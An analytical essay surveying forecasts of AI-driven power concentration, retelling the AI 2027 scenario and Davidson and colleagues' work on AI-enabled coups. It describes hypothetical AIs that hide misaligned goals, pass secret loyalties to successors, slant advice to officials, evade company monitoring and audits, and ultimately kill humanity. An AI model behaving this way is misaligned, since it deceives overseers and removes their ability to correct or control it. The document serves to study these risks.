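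Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival would act before it lost. A state close to superintelligence threatens the others whether it controls the AI or loses control of it. The others could secretly sabotage its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side would hold back because it expects the other to wreck any attempt at dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up.

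In a note to his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner predicts strong incentives to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains an irreversible lead. Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner wants to protect American data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation for strikes on them. The threat might deter missile strikes, but a government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over a training run that failed for unclear reasons.

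The state project could make sabotage easier in some ways. Every rival could tell from trillions of dollars in public spending what was happening and roughly where. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built with existing components could bring Chinese sabotage tools into its data centres, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

MAIM has critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One difficulty is knowing when to strike. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses an earlier proposal to enforce a ban on advanced AI by bombing data centres. That proposal assumes that other countries can monitor AI progress and that an attack would stop it in time. Deterrence by sabotage depends on the same assumptions. A new algorithm that makes existing chips ten times more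 useful may be much harder to detect from outside than a nuclear launch.

*Against racing to AGI* also argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against critics by arguing that states would probably threaten sabotage with or without a framework for it, and that agreed measures could make those threats less likely to end in war.

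This reply doesn't show that deterrence would work, but the objection to Aschenbrenner doesn't depend on that. If the American lead is two months, one act of sabotage that causes a three-month delay would erase it. A two-year lead would survive that delay, though it would also give the rival more time to try again.

### The forecasts in 2026

The deadline for the leaks Aschenbrenner predicted passed in June 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right. *America's Superintelligence Project* considers it likely that several foreign powers have penetrated the laboratories, but successful spying is kept secret. Strong Chinese models would not prove that leaks occurred, since Chinese researchers can make their own discoveries.

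Aschenbrenner's prediction about Washington has come partly true. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* records that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That was only a recommendation, but the forecast has not failed yet, because his dates for the start of the Project run from late 2026 to 2028. He will have been wrong about the state if, by the end of 2028, AI is doing nearly all AI research and private companies still command it. If AI research still depends mainly on people by then, he will have been wrong about the technology, and his prediction about the government will remain untested.

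## AI 2027: the company and the executive branch come to share control

In *AI 2027*, the leading developer, OpenBrain, tells the White House about its best AI nine months before the public learns of it. OpenBrain's leaders and a group of officials end up managing the project together, under a contract rather than a law. By contrast, the Omega Team hides from the government, and Aschenbrenner expects the government to absorb the leading developer.

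Until the end of 2026, OpenBrain behaves much like an ordinary AI company. In late 2025 it finishes a model, Agent-1, and uses it to make its own algorithmic progress 50% faster. It releases Agent-1 in early 2026, when rivals' public models catch up with the one it sells. Late in the year it adds a version that costs a tenth as much, and its revenue for 2026 is $35 billion. At this stage, competition forces the company to sell good models, so the ones its customers use are only months behind those it uses internally.

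In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into one project under the fictional company DeepCent, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. Late in 2026 the US Department of Defense begins paying OpenBrain for work on hacking, data analysis and research, under a contract that OpenBrain announces quietly.

### January to September 2027

The gap between OpenBrain's internal AI and its products widens quickly in 2027.

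| Month in 2027 | Best AI inside OpenBrain | Speed of algorithmic progress | Best AI OpenBrain sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | 3 times normal | Agent-1 |
| March | Agent-3 | 4 times normal | Agent-1 |
| June | Agent-3 | 10 times normal | Agent-1 |
| August | Agent-3 | 25 times normal | Agent-3-mini |
| September | Agent-4 | 50 times normal | Agent-3-mini |

If the last two speeds each hold for a whole month, OpenBrain makes 75 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in August and September. At the start of October, its customers are therefore more than six years of ordinary progress behind the company, even though it released a new model in July.

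In January, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model. It also wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research, and training is still improving the model so fast that there is little point in turning it into a product.

In *AI 2027*, about 250 people are allowed to know what Agent-2 can do. Of these, 200 are from OpenBrain, including 140 who work on making the AI more capable and 10 who work on alignment. The other 50 are government officials: 15 from the White House, 10 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute. None of the officials works for Congress or the courts. Chinese spies inside OpenBrain also know what Agent-2 can do, so the Chinese government is better informed about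 it than Congress is.

In February, OpenBrain formally presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute because the executive branch is the only actor that can still stop the company. Congress and the courts are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President. If OpenBrain kept quiet, the White House might find out anyway and be angry. A friendly White House can also reduce bureaucratic obstacles, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors.

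Officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI moves from fifth to second place on the administration's list of priorities, and a staff member drafts a memo for the President with options as far-reaching as nationalising the company. His advisers from the technology industry tell him this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He only adds security requirements to the defence contract.

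In AI 2027, tighter security requirements come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights. The White House responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. These staff give the government its first permanent presence inside the company, though no one in Washington has decided to take OpenBrain over. Beijing had begun merging its own AI companies seven months earlier.

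By May, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3. The defence contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles or their jobs. So do some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because they might talk to the press. The clearances therefore guard against leaks to the American public as well as to China, but they don't fully prevent either, and one spy remains.

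The British government learns nothing about Agent-3, even though OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment. OpenBrain defined deployment as release outside the company, so it can run Agent-3 internally for months without breaking its promise. Apollo Research's warning about how regulators read the word "deploy" applies directly to this case.

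By July, rival US companies have released models nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They ask the government for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain down, but fail because the early briefings have already won the President's support for OpenBrain. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. External testers get the model only a week before its release. By now, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

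In August, the White House realises how much AI is speeding up research. Officials could think of AI as a very good assistant when it only doubled or tripled the pace, but now they draw up emergency plans. If America's lead is in danger, the government could take other US companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against 10% for DeepCent. The Pentagon also prepares to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. The government taps OpenBrain employees' phones, which exposes the last spy, and gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3.

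The President also wonders whether the AI is on his side and asks how alignment works. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. He can't check this independently, and the company doesn't know whether it's true. The executive branch can watch Agent-3 hack a network or write a program, but it has to rely on OpenBrain for information about Agent-3's goals, and OpenBrain wants to continue development.

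OpenBrain completes Agent-4 in September. The company runs 300,000 copies, each a better AI researcher than any human, and puts them in charge of its cybersecurity. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. The safety team finds signs of this and asks OpenBrain's leaders to stop using the model. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

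### The leak and the Oversight Committee

In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and members of the alignment team. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments realise that the models they had seen were obsolete, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause.

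White House officials, already nervous before the leak, fear that the AI is misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that voters will lose their jobs. They expand the defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. They consider replacing the chief executive with somebody they trust, but give up after the company's employees protest. They then tell the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight, although White House officials had known about the company's unreleased AI since January.

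The committee is a compromise between the government and the company, which need each other. The government could stop the company's work but couldn't do it itself. The chief executive's staff can still protect him, even though AI now does most of their research. Congress can ask questions in public, but the contract gives it no seat on the committee. For the sake of specificity, *AI 2027* tentatively makes the contract an "other transaction" agreement, a type that falls outside many of the usual procurement rules.

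The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give China the lead, unless the United States attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral. He proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

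### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little and edits its written rules until the warning signs go away, but Agent-4's goals don't change. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027.

Agent-5 wins over the committee first. Most members already believe the AI is probably safe, and nothing bad has happened since they voted. Agent-5 offers to improve power plants, develop profitable products, lobby the government for OpenBrain and help the military beat China. The committee gives it more freedom in all these areas. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

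In December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, though it slants some of it, and passes offers of political favours between senators. People who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup now, but humans could probably still switch it off. It puts certainty ahead of speed, so it works through the existing government.

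*AI 2027* says in an appendix on persuasion that the story would work as written even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Unlike a lobbyist, Agent-5 also gives better and faster advice than anyone else. But the plot requires officials from different departments and parties to take advice from the same AI, and to keep doing so after a newspaper has reported that its predecessor was out of control. The scenario's explanation is that people stop listening to predictions of AI disasters because earlier ones did not come true.

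In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The commanders reluctantly take humans out of military decisions. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the government waives ordinary regulations and AI plans production. Investors supply trillions of dollars, and human workers build the factories, following instructions Agent-5 sends to their phones and glasses.

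By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. Even without outside trade, this robot economy would double in about a year, whereas the present world economy takes about 20. AI 2027 starts from the conversion of American industry in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent managers could convert industry about five times as fast. It also cites Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons itself. That comparison is generous, because other companies make many of the parts and a car can't build another factory.

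In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. The treaty is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs. By then, robots and drones could overpower any human resistance, but Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, to kill them with biological weapons.

In this ending, nobody seizes office, and politicians and managers keep their jobs but stop deciding anything important. The Oversight Committee gives away its power through a series of votes and approvals, each of which looks reasonable if the AI is loyal and China is close behind.

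### The slowdown ending

The other ending requires only two of the committee's ten members to change sides. Public pressure and their own fears lead the members to vote 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, and the company shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but the researchers would notice if it started plotting. It is also less useful, speeding up algorithmic progress to 20 times the normal rate, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

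As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. In November the President restores it by using the Defense Production Act, much as the August plan proposed. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest US companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders could have fought this in court for months, but they accept token payments because they get a place in the merged project. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and by February 2028 its AI is ahead again.

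OpenBrain can spend October on a weaker model because no American rival is close enough to overtake it in that time. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only one month behind. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down once it learns the model is misaligned.

In January 2028 the researchers produce Safer-2, the first of these systems that is both aligned and readable. Safer-3 follows in February and advises the chief executive and the President. It sets out three choices for dealing with China: do nothing, race to an overwhelming advantage, or make a deal. The President consults the committee and chooses the race. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories and converting them to make robots. By April it has Safer-4, a superintelligence.

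The race ends in a deal. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and doesn't care about China, so it secretly agrees with Safer-4 to give up China's interests in exchange for resources in space. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but the Chinese government and the public hear only about a peace treaty. In 2030, pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that the AIs on both sides had planned for years. Other countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. By then, the humans who control OpenBrain's AI have achieved, without a war, nearly everything Aschenbrenner thought a decisive lead could achieve.

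### What stops one member from taking over

After the merger in November 2027, the project's leaders begin to see how much power they have. The Spec, a document of goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow, is vague about whose orders the AIs should follow, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. Some of them dream of taking over the world. Each can tell himself that he must act before somebody worse does. An executive fears that the President will claim the AIs' loyalty, and a President may think it wrong that an unelected chief executive controls the AIs.

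In *AI 2027*, nobody tries to give the AI a secret loyalty in November, mostly for personal reasons. Some of the people who could do it have moral objections. Others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI would betray them. They also don't want to deceive the alignment team while it is trying to save their lives. The one technical obstacle is that researchers can read Safer-1's reasoning to look for misalignment, so they would probably also notice a secret loyalty to one of their bosses.

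The committee then adopts formal rules. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

- Any change to the Spec needs the approval of the full committee.
- The AIs must put orders that the committee has formally approved above orders from any one leader.
- They should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all conversations with the AI, apart from customers' data.

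The rule about future AIs closes a loophole described in the appendix on power grabs. If the Spec requires AIs to obey the chief executive, he can order them to build successors that are secretly loyal to him. This probably wouldn't be illegal, so training the AIs to follow the law wouldn't stop it. In the story about the chief executive, which is set in the same world, the plotter avoids the rule by acting before the committee exists.

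The shared logs make it hard for committee members to plot with the AI's help. If the President asks Safer-3 how to force an executive off the committee, that executive's staff can read the question and the answer. In March 2028 the logs also prevent members from secretly getting campaign advice for their favourite candidate. The members support different candidates, so after some argument they give both major parties the same access. Some act on principle. The members also know that anyone who lost the argument could go to the press, and that Congress, the courts and the public would object to a committee choosing the next President.

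These protections get weaker as the AI improves. People can no longer follow Safer-3's reasoning directly, so they rely on Safer-2 to check it, and anyone looking for a secret loyalty has to trust the older AI's report. Later systems check each other in the same way, so a loyalty missed once could pass to later systems. The exception for customers' data also becomes more important in May 2028, when OpenBrain sells a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still smarter than any human. A committee member could then ask it for advice from a private account, unless the committee had changed the rule or the public version refused to help.

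The rules restrain the committee as a whole much less than they restrain any single member. Members can watch each other, but outsiders can't read the logs. If a simple majority can approve an order, as in the vote on Agent-4, that majority could order the AI to do things that no member could demand alone.

The election shows how shared control could matter even when the committee means to be fair. The Vice President is far behind in March and five points ahead by September. In between, the administration announces the treaty with China and releases more information, and OpenBrain secretly instructs the public version of Safer-4 to improve people's opinion of AI. Both candidates can use the AI to write speeches, but only the Vice President belongs to the administration that pushed AI forward. When the opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AI, the Vice President replies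 that Congress would be too slow. Most voters accept this, and he wins easily.

AI 2027 says in an appendix on who rules in the long run that the committee probably could not keep its power while leaving democracy intact. People with good AI advisers would eventually work out who controls the country and demand a say. The committee would then have to give up its control or use it to end democracy.

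In the hopeful version, the committee splits, and members who want to share power tell Congress or the press what the others are planning. Because the committee is divided, the AIs don't serve one side alone, and Congress has enough influence to take a share of control. Power might then spread further, since a bigger group is more likely to include people who care about everyone else. In the other version, ambitious members remove or buy off those who object. Some of the ambitious members have committed crimes on their way up and fear what superintelligent investigators would find. The AI can offer them plans with almost no risk of failure, perhaps including ways to keep elections while controlling what voters think.

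AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible. In its account, the struggle would mostly be over by the end of 2028, because Safer-4 could have foreseen it, and by 2030 the members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody outside did. The optimistic last pages of the slowdown ending, with cures for diseases and cities in space, are compatible with either outcome.

### How far the authors stand behind the story

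*AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arrive in March 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but it was not their median, so the dates were never firm predictions. Lifland's median was 2030, and the team's July 2025 update made the median a year and a half later.

AI 2027 expresses more confidence in its forecasts for 2025 and 2026, which extend existing trends, than in its forecasts for the period after AI starts to speed up AI research. During 2027, the AI in the scenario goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything. AI 2027 gives this as roughly a median guess for how long that step would take, but says it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

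That range also affects the politics. The nine months between the decision to withhold Agent-2 and the creation of the Oversight Committee would become nearly four years at a fifth of the speed. Congress could hold hearings, pass laws and face an election in that time, and the case for telling only the executive branch would be much weaker. At five times the speed, the same events would take less than two months, and even the White House might not have time to set up a committee.

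AI 2027 used tabletop exercises to help find specific events, but a game can't show what an AI smarter than the players would do. It compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also says the story would be more hopeful if the AIs that automate research still thought mostly in honest, readable English, because people would find misalignment much more easily.

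The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, they returned to October 2027 in the scenario and looked for the most likely way that humans could stay in control. They prefer slowing down to racing, but they recommend neither ending as a plan. They think the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and depends on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles.

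The AI Futures Project later recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040, in a July 2026 proposal described in Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, the President closes five companies' projects and puts half of the world's AI computing power under one committee.

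## AI-enabled coups: a few insiders use loyal AI to seize power

In *AI 2027*, some members of the Oversight Committee would like to rule alone, but each would need allies who might betray him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine what happens once a plotter no longer needs allies. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world.

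### Why rulers need other people

A dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them may refuse. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both resigned rather than obey his order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Davidson and colleagues consider this kind of refusal one of the most important checks on power in history.

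A plotter doesn't need everyone's support. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so in a crisis they join the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. Some call the senior officers to a meeting, tell them that everyone in the room supports the coup, and rely on nobody objecting. A tenth of the army can succeed if the rest believe that everyone else has changed sides.

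Holding power after a coup takes more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana so unpopular that it gave power back to a more democratic one. With good enough AI, the officers could have replaced the people who refused to work with them.

Davidson thinks a coup might succeed if 10% of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers stand aside because they fear ending up on the losing side, whereas an AI stands aside if its developers trained it to. If developers had trained the other 90% to defend the constitution, the plotter's AI would be outnumbered nine to one.

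An AI-enabled coup would require AI far better than any that existed in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human equivalents.

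An AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker, so the AI workforce would be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion employees. That is from a quarter to 2,500 times the number of people who work in research and development worldwide, which is about 20 million. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, but the wide range shows that the size of this workforce is very uncertain.

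### Singular loyalty

When an institution replaces its staff with AI, somebody has to decide whose orders the AI will follow. A head of state can argue that it should follow his. Davidson and colleagues describe a country that rushes to buy military robots because a rival power is threatening it. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. In some situations, the robots will obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

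In a second example, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it prioritize his directives. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him continue. In the third example, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits on the AI that replaces their senior engineers because the limits would make it less productive. The AI obeys any legal instruction, which may include one to build a secret loyalty into the next system.

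Even leaders who aren't planning a coup may want loyal AI, because an obedient workforce is useful to anyone in charge. Much of a leader's authority is legitimate, so it is hard to write down exactly when the AI should refuse. An AI may also lack the information to judge whether an order is legal, or its user may lie to it. In a war or a pandemic, people would have less time to object.

American law might not prevent it either. Davidson tells AXRP that the Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the military, but that its framers did not plan for a robot army. He can't be confident that one loyal to the commander-in-chief would be illegal. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, adds that American judges tend to go by the Constitution's text more than its framers' intent.

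Singular loyalty is the simplest of the dangers in the report because the plan is obvious and needs no brilliant adviser. Davidson expects a president with loyal AI forces to begin by ignoring court rulings and sending drones to clear away protesters, rather than by shooting people. Eventually everyone would understand that nobody could stop him. The plan depends on the armed forces having replaced most of their soldiers with AI, because a president who only had better drones would still need people to operate them.

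Some leaders may prefer to limit their own power, since a president who makes the army loyal to his office also makes it loyal to his successor, who may be an opponent. Davidson and colleagues point out that George Washington and most later presidents chose not to seek a third term, and that the US Senate has kept the filibuster although a simple majority could abolish it.

### Secret loyalty

An AI company's chief executive has no legal authority over the army, so he would have to gain its obedience secretly. Davidson and colleagues think executives are the most likely to create secret loyalties, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign spy might also try.

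Davidson and colleagues distinguish a secret loyalty from a backdoor in the narrow sense, which makes an AI misbehave when it receives a particular input. A secretly loyal AI would pursue its master's interests flexibly, even in situations he had not foreseen. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. But this deception is basic and easy to discover, and training an AI to deceive takes a lot of technical work. In 2025 it would have been very difficult to train a prominent system this way without anyone noticing.

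Automated research could make such a coup easier. If AI does the work of building AI, an executive doesn't need help from human engineers, and fewer people are watching. Once one generation of AI is secretly loyal to the executive, it can pass that loyalty on to the next. The company might eventually sell these secretly loyal systems to the government and the military.

Detection will improve too. Auditors can test an AI's behaviour, examine its internal workings and search its training data. Davidson and colleagues fear that the auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or that the company won't give them enough access. Another developer with equally good AI could help the auditors, which is one reason the authors worry most about a single leading project.

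On AXRP, Davidson describes some difficulties for the plotter. If anyone keeps a copy of the AI, a tester might discover the loyalty five years later with a method that didn't exist when it was hidden. The armed forces are also unlikely to let a general-purpose model control every weapon. They would use hundreds of specialised systems, and the company's AI would have to make all of them controllable without any contractor noticing. The military already looks for Chinese tampering and might find the company's tampering instead. Davidson thinks that for most of an intelligence explosion, a company considering the idea might conclude it would probably get caught.

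### Exclusive access

An AI with no special loyalty to a plotter can still help him if his opponents have nothing as good. Davidson and colleagues expect that fewer companies will be able to afford the most advanced AI, and that fewer people within those companies will be allowed to use its most dangerous abilities.

A short delay between internal use and release could then matter a great deal. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will produce three years of ordinary progress, the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. This estimate doesn't cover how far ahead of its rivals a company could get, but the authors consider a coup possible, though less likely, even with several similar companies.

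The chief executive could ask for an AI without safeguards or monitoring, saying he needs it in order to work faster. A head of state could demand the same, citing national security. Today AI researchers need access to the best models to do their jobs, but a company that had automated those jobs could remove their access. In April 2025 no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do, so a handful of people might have had much better AI than anyone else realised.

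Davidson is less sure how insiders would use exclusive access to AI. Studies in which AI proved very persuasive surprised him, but he expects strategic planning to come later because it is harder to train than programming. A computer program either works or doesn't, whereas a political plan may take years to succeed, for reasons nobody can work out. He thinks a head of state with exclusive access would most likely ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army. To seize power with exclusive access alone, the leader would need something closer to science fiction, such as a secret factory that quickly builds superior weapons.

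Davidson and colleagues combine all three dangers in a short story. In 2030 the US government puts advanced AI development under one authority, Project Prometheus, and gives its leader, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. As the project approaches superintelligence, he begins to fear what the Pentagon will do with it. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers miss the hidden loyalty because their own AI is too far behind. The military buys drones, tanks and communication networks from the project. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

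Project Prometheus closely resembles the Project that Aschenbrenner recommends. Aschenbrenner trusts the state's chain of command more than a chief executive, but Reeves is a government appointee, and he gets rid of the people who would have made up that chain. Reeves's plot still depends on a few decisions by others. If the Pentagon had bought half of its robots from a second developer with equally good AI, that developer could have inspected his systems, and its robots could have opposed them.

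### Three routes to power

The report describes several ways to turn these advantages into control of a state.

| Route | Who could take it | Whose refusal no longer matters | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup with the state's own military AI | A head of state, a senior officer or the AI's developer | Soldiers | Several suppliers, and commanders who each control only a few weapons |
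| Privately built forces | The leaders of an AI company | Engineers and factory workers who might report the plan | Government supervision of weapons research and robot factories |
| The dismantling of checks by an elected leader | A president or prime minister | Civil servants and party allies | Courts, legislators and journalists with equally good AI |

A plotter could also hack military AI that someone else controls. A small part of it might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

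Arms manufacturers already build enough weapons for a coup, but Davidson tells AXRP that he doesn't know of one that has used its weapons that way. Their planes need pilots, whom the armed forces train, and a country buys from several manufacturers. A company that made autonomous weapons would not need pilots, and if it supplied the whole military, it would have no rival manufacturer to oppose it. The closest historical cases are the "banana republics", poor countries where a rich foreign fruit company could help arrange a coup, but they are weak evidence about what an AI company could do to the United States.

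A private force would also be hard to hide, because the factory supplying it would need land, materials and electricity, all of which leave records. The Omega Team's studios would have left similar records. Davidson and colleagues want governments to supervise any factory that could quickly switch from making ordinary robots to making weapons, whatever its owner says it is for.

The third route has the most precedents. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, but Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as countries where elected leaders have removed checks on their own power, and says many commentators see the same happening in the United States. Such leaders usually need a justification their supporters can accept. A leader who replaced those supporters with AI could go further than they would have allowed.

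A president can also act openly, because he has legal authority and can publicly defend his plan if someone objects. An AI company automatically gets exclusive access to its own AI, but it could be ruined if its plan is discovered. Davidson sees arguments on both sides about which is more likely to succeed.

His report leaves out some other possibilities without judging how plausible they are. A company with a lasting monopoly might, without breaking any law, grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned nearly everything. Extremely persuasive AI might convince people to hand over control of the government voluntarily. Tegmark's Omega Team combines these two methods.

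### The chief executive who takes over quietly

Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project has no single moment at which anyone seizes power. It begins in July 2027, when OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers. The chief executive founded the company to cure diseases and perhaps make people immortal, but he also likes being in charge. He expects the government to panic once it understands what AI can do, and to nationalise his company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI. He wonders whether he could make the company's AI secretly loyal to him.

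He lacks the technical knowledge himself, and he doesn't ask his engineers because the request may be treasonous. Instead he asks his own copy of Agent-3, which has no safeguards and keeps no record of their conversations. He becomes more convinced the longer they talk.

In August 2027 officials are calling for more oversight, and he feels he is running out of time. He gives the order and puts off deciding whether to use the result. His AI gets past the company's monitoring with the help of a few employees who don't know what he is really doing. When Agent-4 comes online, it appears to follow OpenBrain's published rules, but its real goal is to serve him.

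Later in 2027, the President creates the Oversight Committee by executive order, and the chief executive loses his special access and becomes one voter among several. Some of the other members consider taking more power for themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. The committee believes it controls Agent-4. Agent-4 passes its loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5.

By early 2028 OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, whose AI could still compete for influence and might reveal what Agent-5 is doing. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government that the country needs a single project to stay ahead of China. The President uses the Defense Production Act to transfer the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, in a deal made to look like an equal partnership. The rival chief executives distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist on having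 their own AI inspect Agent-5. Their AI finds nothing because Agent-5 is now too capable for it. Officials attribute the rival executives' remaining doubts to envy, and they are partly right.

In late 2028 Agent-5 spreads through the economy, the government and the military. The Pentagon cautiously asks only for small, specialised AI for its weapons, but the AI that Agent-5 supplies has hidden flaws. Agent-5 writes speeches for everyone, but better ones for the chief executive and his friends. It also influences which stories about him people see on social media. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser.

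He could probably stage a coup now, but he doesn't need to. He replaces the President's advisers with his own people one at a time, until he resembles a shogun ruling in the name of a powerless emperor. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before their leader meets the President for the official ceremony. People joke about his power at first and gradually come to accept it. He also takes charge of American expansion into space. There is peace and prosperity, though Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could instead bring a police state or even genocide.

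### The four assumptions and the estimate

Kastner begins by stating what the plot needs:

1. Developers learn to align AI in time, so that it has the goals they intend.
2. Checking an AI's goals is harder than giving it those goals, so nobody discovers the plot.
3. One company and one country have a clear lead.
4. The company's chief executive wants power and takes the opportunity.

Many AI safety researchers doubt the first assumption, which would also have to come true without much help from the state. If alignment were so hard that the government had to coordinate a slowdown, officials would probably be watching the company closely, which would make it harder for a chief executive to plot. The third assumption rules out close rivals, who might inspect OpenBrain's AI before it could fool them.

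Kastner leaves readers to judge the fourth. He quotes an email by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, from court documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Sutskever wrote that the company aimed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and he worried that its structure might allow one of the founders to become a dictator. The email shows that people at the company took the danger seriously years earlier, but not that any of them would have tried to become a dictator. Davidson and colleagues think a plotter will most likely start out wanting much less than a whole country. Kastner's chief executive fits this, since at first he wants only to keep the government from pushing him aside.

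The AI Futures Project estimates a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. The overall probability is therefore lower. It is 1.8% to 18% if the chance of AI takeover is 10%, and 1% to 10% if that chance is 50%. The estimate would be higher if it also included small groups.

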